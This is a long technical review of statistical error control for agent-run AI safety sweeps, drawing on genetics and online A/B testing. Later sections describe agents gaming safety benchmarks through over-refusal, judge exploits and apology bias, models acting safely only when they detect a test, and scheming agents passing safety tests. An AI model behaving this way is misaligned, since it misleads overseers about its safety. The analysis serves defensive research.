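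In simulations, most of Stephens's 95% lower limits held between 92% and 96% of the time. For positive discoveries, they held only 84–86% of the time when the true effects were asymmetric but the fitted prior was symmetric. The single-peak assumption is also false in the running example, which has a second peak at 3 points. In Stephens's simulations with two peaks, the method slightly underestimated the share of nulls.

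### Do multilevel models make corrections unnecessary?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a multilevel model, another name for a hierarchical one, can make the problem of multiple comparisons disappear. They doubt that any effect is ever exactly zero. In their view, researchers should worry about getting its sign or its size wrong. Classical corrections leave the estimates where they are and widen the intervals. A multilevel model pulls the estimates together instead, which divides the standardized difference between any two of them by

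√(1 + σ²/τ²)

When true effects barely differ, this divisor is large and few comparisons stand out. The divisor is close to 1 when true effects differ a lot, so the model corrects very little, even with thousands of comparisons.

They tested this with simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. In each simulated study they compared every pair of schools.

| Spread of true effects | Method | Comparisons that were significant | Share of those with the right sign |
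|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Multilevel model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, separate estimates produced at least one significant comparison in 47% of simulations, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. On real test scores from US states, where the true differences are large, the multilevel model supported more claims than an FDR correction did.

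The weakness is that the simulations drew the true effects from a normal distribution, which the model also assumed. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "puts more of a burden on the model". In the running example, where the model is wrong, the normal prior gives a candidate at least a 95% chance of a positive gain if it scores above 2.65 points. This cutoff is about as strict as BH at 10%, so the shrinkage does act as a correction. But a candidate right at the cutoff has a 37% chance of being null, compared with a 5% chance of no improvement under the model. For a winner that scores 5.5 points, the model's 95% interval is 0.7 to 2.8, which excludes the true gain of 3.

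BH needs valid p-values and a condition on their dependence, but its guarantee holds for any distribution of true effects. A multilevel model has no such guarantee if its prior has the wrong shape. Gelman and colleagues concede that FDR methods may suit fields like genetics, where a few effects are real and a vast number are zero. A large safety sweep may resemble genetics more than the eight-schools example, and some of its candidates are exact nulls, such as the unchanged models that agents re-ran in the automated alignment study.

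### When a few interventions have very large effects

The shape of the prior also determines whether a team should run a few large tests or many small ones. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) compares these strategies for a company with a limited number of users. The better strategy depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly large effects become rare. If the share of ideas with an effect above x falls like x^(−α), then α measures how quickly this happens.

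An earlier version, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), gives a short argument for the dividing line. A test with n users detects effects larger than some multiple of 1/√n. The total value of ideas above a size x is proportional to x^(−(α − 1)), so the value of the test grows like n^((α − 1)/2). The value of one more user is then proportional to

n^((α − 3)/2)

If α is below 3, each extra user is worth less than the one before, and the company should spread its users over as many ideas as possible. If α is above 3, a small test is almost worthless, and the company should concentrate on fewer ideas.

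In about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, the 2018 version estimated α at 1.15 for the main measure of search success. It was about 4 for two measures of long-term use, so the better strategy can depend on the metric. On the main measure, running 20% more experiments, each smaller, would have raised the expected gain by about 18%.

A safety sweep shows the same reversal. The table divides 2 million scored answers in two ways and applies BH at 5%.

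| Real improvements | 2,000 candidates, 1,000 prompts each | 10,000 candidates, 200 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of candidates, 3 points each | 50 found | about 1 found |
| 1% of candidates, 8 points each | 20 found | 56 found |

Many small tests find almost no improvements when effects are modest, but when effects are rare and large, they find nearly three times as many as fewer, larger tests do. This comparison ignores the cost of training five times as many models. Azevedo and colleagues similarly ignore every cost of an experiment except the users it takes up. The comparison also assumes that the agents' extra 8,000 ideas are as good as the first 2,000.

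Fat tails also change the shrinkage, so that larger estimates shrink proportionally less. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) calculated the shrinkage for a typical Bing experiment in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*. A measured gain of 2.4 standard errors shrinks to about a fifth of its size, because most ideas do almost nothing and this one was probably lucky. A gain of 3.6 standard errors keeps about 60% of its size, because a rare large effect is a more likely explanation than luck. A normal prior would shrink both by the same proportion.

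A few faulty results could make ordinary effects look fat-tailed, so Azevedo and colleagues discarded every experiment with signs of a technical fault. In a safety sweep, a bug that marks every answer safe would look like a 20-point improvement, and a fat-tailed prior would barely shrink that estimate.

### Shrinkage in an agent's sweep

A correct posterior already takes all the scores into account, so it stays valid for the winner or any other candidate the team picks after looking at the results. But this requires the right prior and the right model of the noise, and an agent's sweep makes both hard to get right.

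Proposals change over time. If the share of candidates with real effects rises from 1% early in the sweep to 9% at the end, a candidate with an estimated effect of 3.4 points has a 25% chance of being null early on and a 3% chance at the end. A model that pools the whole sweep gives 6% in both cases. Including the round as a variable helps only if the share changes smoothly enough to estimate.

**Scores share errors.** Efron's method assumes independent estimates, as *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out, and Stephens lists independence among the assumptions that are hardest to relax. When the shared error comes from a common baseline, the analyst can use the sweep itself to correct it, because the error appears as a shift in the whole distribution of measured gains. Strimmer (2008), in *A unified approach to false discovery rate estimation*,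 uses an *empirical null*, a distribution of null scores estimated from the data instead of assumed.

When the baseline and candidates answer separate samples of prompts, subtracting the shift also removes half the variance of each comparison. BH at 10% would then find about 95 of the 100 real improvements, compared with 62 in the independent sweep. But the method assumes that a typical candidate does nothing, so if every candidate contained the same helpful change, the subtraction would erase its effect.

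**Agents adapt to the prompts.** The candidate built from 20 lucky changes scored 3.75 points despite having no true effect. Shrinkage still gives it a 2% chance of being null and an estimated gain of 2.9 points, because the model treats the score as a true effect plus ordinary noise.

Recent Bayesian work on language model evaluation addresses other parts of the problem. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) estimates a model's success rate from repeated attempts and recommends declaring a difference between two models only when their intervals don't overlap. With independent 95% intervals of equal width, about five of 1,900 interventions with no effect would still appear to be improvements. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses a hierarchical model whose groups are clusters of similar prompts, not families of interventions.

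**The winner's estimate depends on the tail of the prior, where the sweep provides little information.** Only two or three candidates in the running example score above 5 points. The normal prior puts a 5.5-point winner's true gain at 1.8 points, and the correct distribution puts it at 3.0. A prior with the shape fitted to Bing, rescaled so that one standard error is 1 point, would put it at about 5.0. Estimating the shape from the sweep doesn't solve the problem, because the standard nonparametric fit places all its weight on a limited number of points and, as Azevedo and colleagues note, can never have a fat tail. Scoring the winner on 1,000 new prompts gives an estimate that needs no prior. With a standard error of 1 point, it would usually distinguish a true gain of 1.8 from 5.0, but not from 3.0.

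## What genetics and online experimentation require before a claim

Geneticists and website companies both test thousands of hypotheses, and both announced many false discoveries before they settled on safeguards. These safeguards include a p-value cutoff and rules for what happens before and after a test.

### The candidate-gene period

When measuring genetic variants was still expensive, researchers tested a few genes that seemed biologically relevant to a disease. For depression, the favourite was 5-HTTLPR, a variant in a gene that helps control serotonin. Early studies linked it to depression, but attempts to replicate them gave inconsistent results. Many researchers then made subtler claims, for example that the variant matters only for people who have lived through stressful events. The best-known paper making this claim had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018.

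*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) cites a review of 103 studies of candidate gene–environment interactions. Of the new findings, 96% were significant, compared with 27% of the replication attempts. The median study had 345 participants. A study would need about 34,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, an effect as large as that of the strongest single variant in a later study of 480,000 people. With 345 participants, it would detect that effect only about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% rate at which it would flag a variant with no effect.

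Border and colleagues re-tested 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten papers on depression, using data on 621,214 people. For 16 of the genes, earlier work had concentrated on one particular variant. They tested each of these variants 40 times, eight times on its own and 32 times in combination with circumstances such as childhood trauma. Their p-value cutoff of 0.0031 (0.05/16) was lenient because it corrected for the number of variants but not for the 40 tests of each. One of the roughly 640 tests passed, fewer than the two or so expected by chance alone.

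Border and colleagues used simulations to address an objection from defenders of the original findings, who had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. Even with half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records replaced by coin tosses, they would still almost certainly have detected any effect that a study of 1,000 people had an even chance of finding. The real data also showed a strong link between childhood trauma and depression, so the measurements were good enough to reveal a known effect. They conclude that the earlier findings were false positives, except possibly those for one gene, DRD2. Papers on such genes still appear, and *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) explains again why a large, reproducible effect from one common variant is unlikely.

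### Where 5 × 10⁻⁸ comes from

A genome-wide association study tests variants across the whole genome instead of choosing genes in advance. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so the number of independent tests is much smaller than the number of variants. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* shows how to estimate it. In people of European descent, testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests. "Common" here means that the rarer version makes up more than 5% of copies in the population. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches:

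6,000 × 150 = 900,000, or roughly 1 million independent tests

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

This is a Bonferroni correction, but unlike those in earlier sections, it takes the number of tests from the genome rather than from the researchers' account of what they tried. Leaving out failed variants therefore does not loosen the cutoff. However, the correction does not account for a team testing many diseases or traits.

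In *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*, Xu, Tachmazidou and colleagues (2014) partly blame lenient significance cutoffs for the failures of candidate-gene studies. They report a very high replication rate for findings that met the genome-wide threshold.

The threshold becomes stricter when studies include rarer variants, because there are many more of them. Xu and colleagues simulated 1,000 traits with no genetic cause and recorded the smallest p-value for each, an approach much like the Westfall–Young method. They recommend a cutoff between 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ when common variants are tested singly and rare ones in groups. *Variants in the FTO and CDKAL1 loci have recessive effects on risk* counted 15 million independent variants and used a cutoff of 3 × 10⁻⁹.

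*Genetic architecture of band neutrophil fraction in Iceland* applied a weighted Bonferroni correction to 34 million variants. The p-value cutoff was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for about 9,000 variants with a high predicted impact and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the 27 million least promising ones. Across all groups, the cutoffs multiplied by group size add up to 0.05, as the union bound requires.

No single number has replaced 5 × 10⁻⁸ for rare variants, partly because researchers count independent tests differently. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* reduced 7.5 million variants to 431,896 independent tests, which gives a looser cutoff of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. That study discarded a variant if its neighbours explained more than 20% of its variation, whereas the study with 15 million variants treated two variants as duplicates only if they were at least 90% redundant.

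### Replication, pooling and full release

Geneticists also test their findings on people who were not in the original study, sometimes analyzing both groups together. Most teams can't recruit enough people alone, so they form consortia. One of these, the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, produced the study of 480,000 people. Its members can pool *summary statistics*, which give the estimated effect and its uncertainty for every variant, significant or not.

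Releasing full results lets outsiders check claims that the original team never considered. Border and colleagues used the consortium's summary statistics to re-test candidate genes, after removing the British groups that might overlap with their other data. They couldn't check 5-HTTLPR this way because the released results did not cover variants of its type and they lacked access to much of the raw data.

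A replication also has to be large enough. Border and colleagues tested the consortium's 16 strongest findings in a separate British sample, where only three passed. They had expected between two and seven to pass because the median power was 14%. A safety team that confirms candidates on only 200 new prompts has a similar problem with low power.

### False discoveries on a commercial testing platform

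*False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2021) analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 website experiments run on the commercial platform Optimizely. About 70% of the effects were null. Depending on the estimation method, 18–25% of results significant at the two-sided 5% level were false, as were 28–37% of those significant at the 10% level.

The researchers attribute this mostly to the high share of nulls. With 70% nulls, about 10% of results significant at the 5% level would be false even if the tests had perfect power. The higher rates they found imply that the tests detected only about 35–53% of real effects, so low power probably contributed too. The researchers suggest two-stage tests that start with several variations, much like the screening and confirmation design for a safety sweep.

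MarketerHire's *A/B Testing Tips from Wharton* dates the experiments to 2014. Optimizely now includes FDR control and tests that allow early stopping.

### Naming the metrics and the stopping rule in advance

Many companies divide their metrics before an experiment into *success metrics* (also called primary metrics), which the change should improve, and *guardrail metrics*, such as loading time, which it must not make worse. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes the rule at Spotify, where Schultzberg works. A change can launch if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test.

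Only the success metrics need a Bonferroni correction, because each one gives a useless change another chance to launch, while each guardrail is another test it must pass. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the cutoff is 0.05/2 = 0.025 instead of 0.05/12 = 0.004. Schultzberg adds that wrongly passing a guardrail is harmless if the change truly improves a success metric. Assuming this would be dangerous for an intervention that makes a model safer but much less capable. The intersection–union rule is a better justification for leaving guardrails uncorrected, because it also protects against candidates that do unacceptable damage.

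In 1,296 Spotify experiments, 32% of comparisons met the launch rule without a correction, 23% with Bonferroni and 28% with BH. These figures do not measure power, because nobody knows which changes really worked. The correction covers only the metrics within one experiment. The running example has a single safety metric, so the correction would change nothing and 95 nulls would still pass.

The rule for when to stop an experiment matters just as much. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. It estimates that this raised the false discovery rate among the affected experiments from 33% to 40%. A company can prevent this by fixing the duration in advance or by using *always-valid p-values*, which, like the betting test, allow repeated checks. Spotify mostly uses a third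 method, group sequential testing, which divides the allowed error rate among planned checks of the data. This method usually has more power than always-valid tests when results arrive in batches.

### Re-running surprising winners

Experimenters cite Twyman's law that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". Kohavi and colleagues apply it to a published test in which a new page raised conversions by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. Only 157 people had visited the two versions, so the test had about 3% power to detect a plausible effect. Even if 33% of tested ideas worked, the highest success rate in their table, a significant result from such a test would have a 63% chance of being false.

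In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) re-ran another study with a surprising result, a 55% increase in clicks from rounding the corners of buttons. They fixed the length of each new test in advance.

| Test | Sample | Measured change in clicks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 919 visits | +55% | 0.037 |
| First re-run | 2.8 million users | +0.16% | 0.20 |
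| Second re-run | 2.2 million users | +0.29% | 0.60 |
| Third re-run | 1.9 million users | +0.73% | 0.09 |

With only 919 visits, an increase had to be roughly 50% to be significant. Before any of the new results were available, 87 experienced practitioners correctly predicted a much smaller effect, with a median guess of 0.1%.

Some false winners come from bugs that more data will not expose. When the Wikimedia Foundation tested rounded corners on a request for donations, a bug in how the software assigned or recorded users produced an estimated effect of −15%. A safety team should therefore check the scoring code before paying to repeat an experiment with an unusually good result.

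### Checking the sum of the gains

Because of the winner's curse, a company that adds up the measured gains of every change it launched will overstate the total. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, derives this bias formally. A company can check the total with a *holdback group*, a small random share of users who receive none of the changes. CRO Learning Hub's *Long-Run Effect Estimation* gives a hypothetical case in which 15 launches appear to add 8% in total, but comparing the holdback group with everyone else shows a gain of 4% or even 2%.

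A cheaper option is to split each experiment's data, choosing the winner on one part and measuring its gain on the other, as *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) recommends. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) uses shrinkage because large replication studies are too expensive.

In a safety sweep, the unmodified baseline can serve as the holdback group. Suppose a team combines five candidates chosen at random from the running example's BH list at 10%. On average, their measured gains add up to 18 points, but their true gains add up to 13.5. Testing the combined model against the baseline on new prompts would reveal this shortfall, along with any interference between the interventions.

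### Rules for experiments run by agents

Michael Lindon, a researcher at Netflix, argues in a 2026 article for *ERCIM News* that agents need the same protection as human experimenters who check results too often. He begins with canary tests, in which a company sends new software to a small random group of devices and withdraws it if performance drops. An agent could read the changed code, guess the cause of a fault, edit the code and run another canary test.

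Lindon proposes anytime-valid tests within each experiment, e-BH across its hundreds of related metrics, and online FDR control across the agent's sequence of hypotheses. He warns that without online FDR control, an agent would base new experiments on earlier false discoveries. The article argues for this approach but reports no results. He calls formal guarantees "the only protection available", which overlooks replication. His proposal suits Netflix because every canary test brings new data from users' devices, but a sweep that reuses 1,000 prompts does not meet this condition.

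In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) are more concerned with the choices an agent makes during analysis. They gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855.

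The results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The second agent's confidence interval is more than twice as wide and includes the first agent's estimate, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link. This was also a single pair of runs with instructions to reach a particular answer. It still exposes a weakness in ordinary record-keeping. Both agents had to list every analytic choice, but although such a list shows how an agent reached its answer, it doesn't show how many other answers the agent could have reached.

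Fa and Culjak propose that researchers publish each claim together with the best attempt to refute it. Researchers would submit a runnable analysis package, and reviewers could use their own agents to try to break the main claim. Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's finding as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

### What a safety sweep can adopt

A sweep can combine these practices in one set of rules:

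- **Before the sweep,** the team records the safety metric, the guardrails and the largest loss it would accept on each, the error rate, the stopping rule and the size of the confirmation test.
- **During the sweep,** the scoring program logs every call with the candidate's code, random seed and result, including candidates that an agent abandons.
- **Before announcing a winner,** the team tests it on new prompts, repeats the training and asks a separate agent to look for other explanations, such as a scoring bug or more refusals.
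- **Afterwards,** the team publishes the estimated gain and standard error of every candidate, along with code that reproduces the analysis.

Under the last rule, safety researchers could reuse each other's full results, as geneticists reuse summary statistics. Another laboratory could apply a stricter correction or pool the results with its own tests of the same intervention. Full results from several sweeps would also provide the missing evidence on how often safety interventions work.

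Later agents can adapt to the scores in a full release, a risk that geneticists don't face. The team should therefore publish the complete results only when it is ready to replace the prompts.

### What does not carry over

Safety research can't copy the genome-wide threshold, because it has no fixed list of hypotheses. Every study of common variants draws on the same million or so independent tests, but agents can invent interventions without limit, and there is no natural way to decide whether two of them are the same.

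Even a cutoff as strict as 5 × 10⁻⁸ would not protect a safety team against adaptation, because an intervention can be adjusted to suit the benchmark, while a genetic variant can't change to suit the people in a study. On a benchmark with room for 160 small changes, a candidate built from the changes that improved the score by chance would pass this cutoff despite having no true effect.

Sample size is another obstacle. The button experiments had about 2 million users each, while a safety benchmark may have only 200 prompts. In the running example, detecting a 0.3-point improvement 80% of the time would take about 69,000 prompts, even for a single uncorrected test. Agents can easily write more prompts, but 69,000 variations on a few templates would contain much less information than 69,000 independent prompts.

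Website companies can also measure something close to what they want, such as purchases. Even the rough depression diagnoses in the genetic studies recorded the illness researchers wanted to explain. A safety benchmark is a much less direct measure of how safe a model is in use.

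## Why error control cannot repair a metric that diverges from safety

A candidate's measured gain has three parts:

measured gain = true safety gain + metric error + sampling noise

The *true safety gain*, s, is the drop in unsafe behaviour when people use the model. The *metric error*, e, is the gap between the gain on the metric and the true gain, and it would remain even with unlimited prompts. *Sampling noise* comes from the chance selection of prompts and answers and averages zero.

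The expected measured gain is therefore s + e, and every procedure described so far tests or estimates that sum. An intervention with s = 3 and e = 0 produces the same distribution of scores as one with s = 0 and e = 3, so no calculation based on the scores alone can distinguish them.

In the running example, suppose that half of the 100 real improvements are *hollow*, meaning that they improve the metric but leave safety unchanged.

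| Procedure | Metric improvements found | Safety improvements found | False share, metric | False share, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% | 91 | 45.5 | 51% | 76% |
| BH, 10% | 62 | 31 | 9.5% | 55% |
| BH, 5% | 50 | 25 | 4.8% | 52% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 15 | 7.5 | 0.3% | 50% |
| BH, 10%, with 10,000 prompts | 100 | 50 | 9.5% | 55% |

If a share h of the metric improvements is hollow, then

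false share for safety = 1 − (1 − false share for the metric) × (1 − h)

This can't fall below h, however strict the cutoff. When half the metric improvements are hollow, no cutoff can meet the 9% limit that the earlier cost model set for r = 10.

Metric error can also hide real progress. An intervention with s = 3 and e = −3 appears to have no effect, and testing it on more prompts would only make the team more confident in rejecting it.

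### How the gap grows with the number of candidates

Suppose true gains and metric errors are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and variances σₛ² and σₑ². *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) describes normal true effects as a commonly used model in research on proxy metrics.

 In the shrinkage formula, metric error then acts as a second source of noise. With sampling variance σ², the expected true gain of a candidate measured at y is

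y × σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ² + σ²)

Unlimited prompts remove σ² but leave σₑ². If all three standard deviations are 1 point with 1,000 prompts, the expected true gain is a third of the measured gain. With unlimited prompts, it rises to half. Researchers can't estimate this fraction from the sweep's scores alone, because they can estimate the variance of s + e but not how much of it comes from each term.

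The highest of m draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. With unlimited prompts, the winner's expected metric error is therefore about

√(2 ln m) × σₑ² / √(σₛ² + σₑ²)

The table gives more exact values for σₛ = σₑ = 1 point.

| Candidates | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 3.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
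| 2,000 | 4.9 points | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 5.4 points | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

Under these assumptions, a larger search still helps, because the true gain grows along with the gap. If interventions that inflate the metric also tend to do harm, the fraction is lower and can be negative.

Rare but large errors can also reverse the benefit of a larger search. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 learns a trick that makes the judge mark every answer safe, which adds 20 points to its measured gain but does not affect safety. The other candidates have no metric error, and their true gains have a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner's true gain averages 2.3 points with 100 candidates, 1.2 with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000, because a larger search is more likely to include the trick. Yet this metric's correlation with safety across all candidates is 0.85, compared with 0.71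 for the metric with normal errors, so a high overall correlation is weak evidence that the winner improves safety.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast for independent true values and errors. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, selecting ever-higher scores eventually brings no true gain on average. If the errors have very light tails and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true gain grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the problem, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimization stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi,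 2025) drops the independence assumption and gives an example in which heavy-tailed errors still lead to over-optimization.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too but doesn't prove it. Errors on ordinary text may also be a poor guide to the errors a research agent could find by searching.

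### Metric error in practice

To test whether optimizing several benchmarks at once mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark, then retrained its best method and scored it on others. On the optimized benchmark, the method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two held-out benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so the model became less safe on the first.

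In a repeat of the experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods. Each team optimized a different benchmark. On its team's benchmark, the median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap for HarmBench, 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT. Almost none of this improvement carried over to other benchmarks.

Refusing more requests was an easy way to raise the score. On StrongREJECT, the methods the researchers rejected for over-refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those they accepted. On HarmBench, the figures were 80.1% and 28.6%. With some rejected methods, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

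The same pattern appeared among the top scores in the week-long search on the 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, more than twice the accepted winner's 21.6, but it failed the check for refusing too many harmless requests, as did every submission that scored between the two. Without that check, choosing the highest score would have selected a submission with a large metric error.

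A model that recognizes tests creates another kind of metric error. Suppose an intervention teaches a model to behave safely only when it classifies a prompt as a test, which it does for 80% of benchmark prompts and 20% of real ones. If the unsafe rate starts at 20% in both settings, it falls by 16 points on the benchmark but only 4 points in real use. New prompts from the same benchmark would show the same 16-point drop.

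Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76–89% of the time, depending on the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for each of the six models it studied, simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations.

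These results show that models have an ability, but not that they tend to act on it. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by manipulating the internal signals associated with recognizing a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. In their week-long runs, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model show more signs of recognizing a test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

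Judges can also have systematic preferences. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the start of an answer and asked 11 judges to compare it with the original. The two versions were equally safe, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, and eight other judges preferred it by at least 39. The effect was smaller when judges compared two different models, where adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. Panels of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The judges are all old models, so current ones may have different preferences, but an agent can exploit any consistent preference.

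### Correlated errors in automated alignment research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this concern to whole research programmes in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe, and argue that it could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

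Bowkis and colleagues start from the fact that researchers can't safely test an advanced AI by letting it act where it could cause serious harm. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. This is what the paper calls a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria for success and people make systematic errors in judging it.

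They expect agents' errors in such tasks to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, produce too much work to review carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow. If agents begin to design the metrics themselves, a flaw in one metric will affect all the research that optimizes it.

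Even correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a hidden weakness. Agents may share weights and training data, reviewers may share biases, and papers may share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, meaning it isn't pursuing a hidden goal.

A hypothetical example shows how much the shared weakness can matter. Suppose an agent has a 50% prior probability of scheming, and each of ten papers reports a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes a third of the time. If the tests are independent, passing all ten reduces the probability to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten tests rest on a false assumption that lets a scheming agent pass every one, the probability is about 1 in 6. More papers based on the same assumption would not lower it.

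In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on later experiments in this way, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

The paper gives an argument but does not measure how often this happens. It acknowledges that human research has correlated errors too, and that many of the errors agents make today are relatively easy to catch. Chen and colleagues respond by limiting their study to failures that existing benchmarks can measure, and they use those benchmarks to judge whether a fix works. That makes individual results easier to check, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks represent the failure, and their own single-benchmark experiment shows how poorly one benchmark can represent it.

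### What a separate measure can reveal

That experiment also supports a reply to the pessimistic argument, because the divergence showed up on other benchmarks. In the main study, the held-out benchmark and the audits provided the same kind of check, and the gains mostly carried over.

The separate measure has to assess safety in a different way from the original metric. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent memorized the data used to score it, but stopped once its instructions disclosed that a held-out set existed. Held-out data can catch memorization, but if the same judge scores both sets, its biases affect both scores.

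In the running example, suppose the team takes the candidates on the BH list at 10% and retests each one at an uncorrected 5% level on 1,000 prompts from a different safety measure. Interventions that really improve safety gain 3 points on this measure too.

| Hollow improvements that also fool the second measure | Candidates that pass both | False share, safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 6% |
| 20% | 35 | 20% |
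| 50% | 43 | 35% |
| 100% | 57 | 50% |

A second measure whose errors are independent of the first's removes nearly all the interventions that improve the first measure but not safety. If both measures have the same errors, the second removes almost none of these interventions, and the agreement between the two measures gives false reassurance.

Averaging many measures has the same limit as adding correlated judges. If the measures' errors have equal variances and an average correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of them reduces error variance no more than averaging two independent measures would. With σₛ = σₑ and unlimited prompts, averaging raises the expected true gain from half the measured gain to at most two-thirds.

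Researchers can check a benchmark by comparing its scores with those of other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores for the same concept should correlate with each other (*convergent validity*), and more strongly than with scores for different concepts (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks for the same concept consistently ranked models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks did not. The safety benchmarks are not necessarily bad, because safety may have several distinct parts.

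*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) also points out that two measures may agree only because both track general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) controlled for two knowledge benchmarks and still found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent behaviour, and resistance to jailbreaks. However, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and the two measures overlap in what they test.

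### Testing the target itself

If a team can sometimes observe the target, it can test claims about safety directly. Suppose that careful human labels are an acceptable measure of whether an answer is safe. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small labelled sample to correct a judge's bias, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes. For a comparison with the baseline, the correction is

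corrected gain = judge's gain − average of (judge's gain − human-labelled gain) on the labelled prompts

In the running example, suppose the judge's and the humans' paired scores differ by one on 10% of prompts. With 500 labelled prompts, separate from the 1,000 that only the judge scores, the corrected gain has a standard error of 1.7 points. A 5% test without a multiple-testing correction would then detect a true 3-point safety gain 53% of the time, compared with 79% if there were 2,000 labelled prompts. Adding prompts that only the judge scores can't replace the human labels, because it doesn't reduce uncertainty about the judge's bias.

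The labels should cover the candidate's own answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects scores using the judge's accuracy on safe and unsafe examples, but that accuracy may change if a candidate learns to apologize before giving a harmful answer. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), tests with prediction-powered corrections controlled their false-positive rates even when several judge biases combined. The paper's software requires at least 15 labelled items because such corrections can perform poorly with very few labels.

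Labelling answers from all 2,000 candidates would be expensive. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values*, use the cheap metric to decide which candidates to test properly. Let F be a non-negative score from the metric and E a valid e-value from an audit of the target. The team chooses γ between 0 and 1, then:

1. It audits the candidate with probability 1 − γ/F, or never if F is at most γ.
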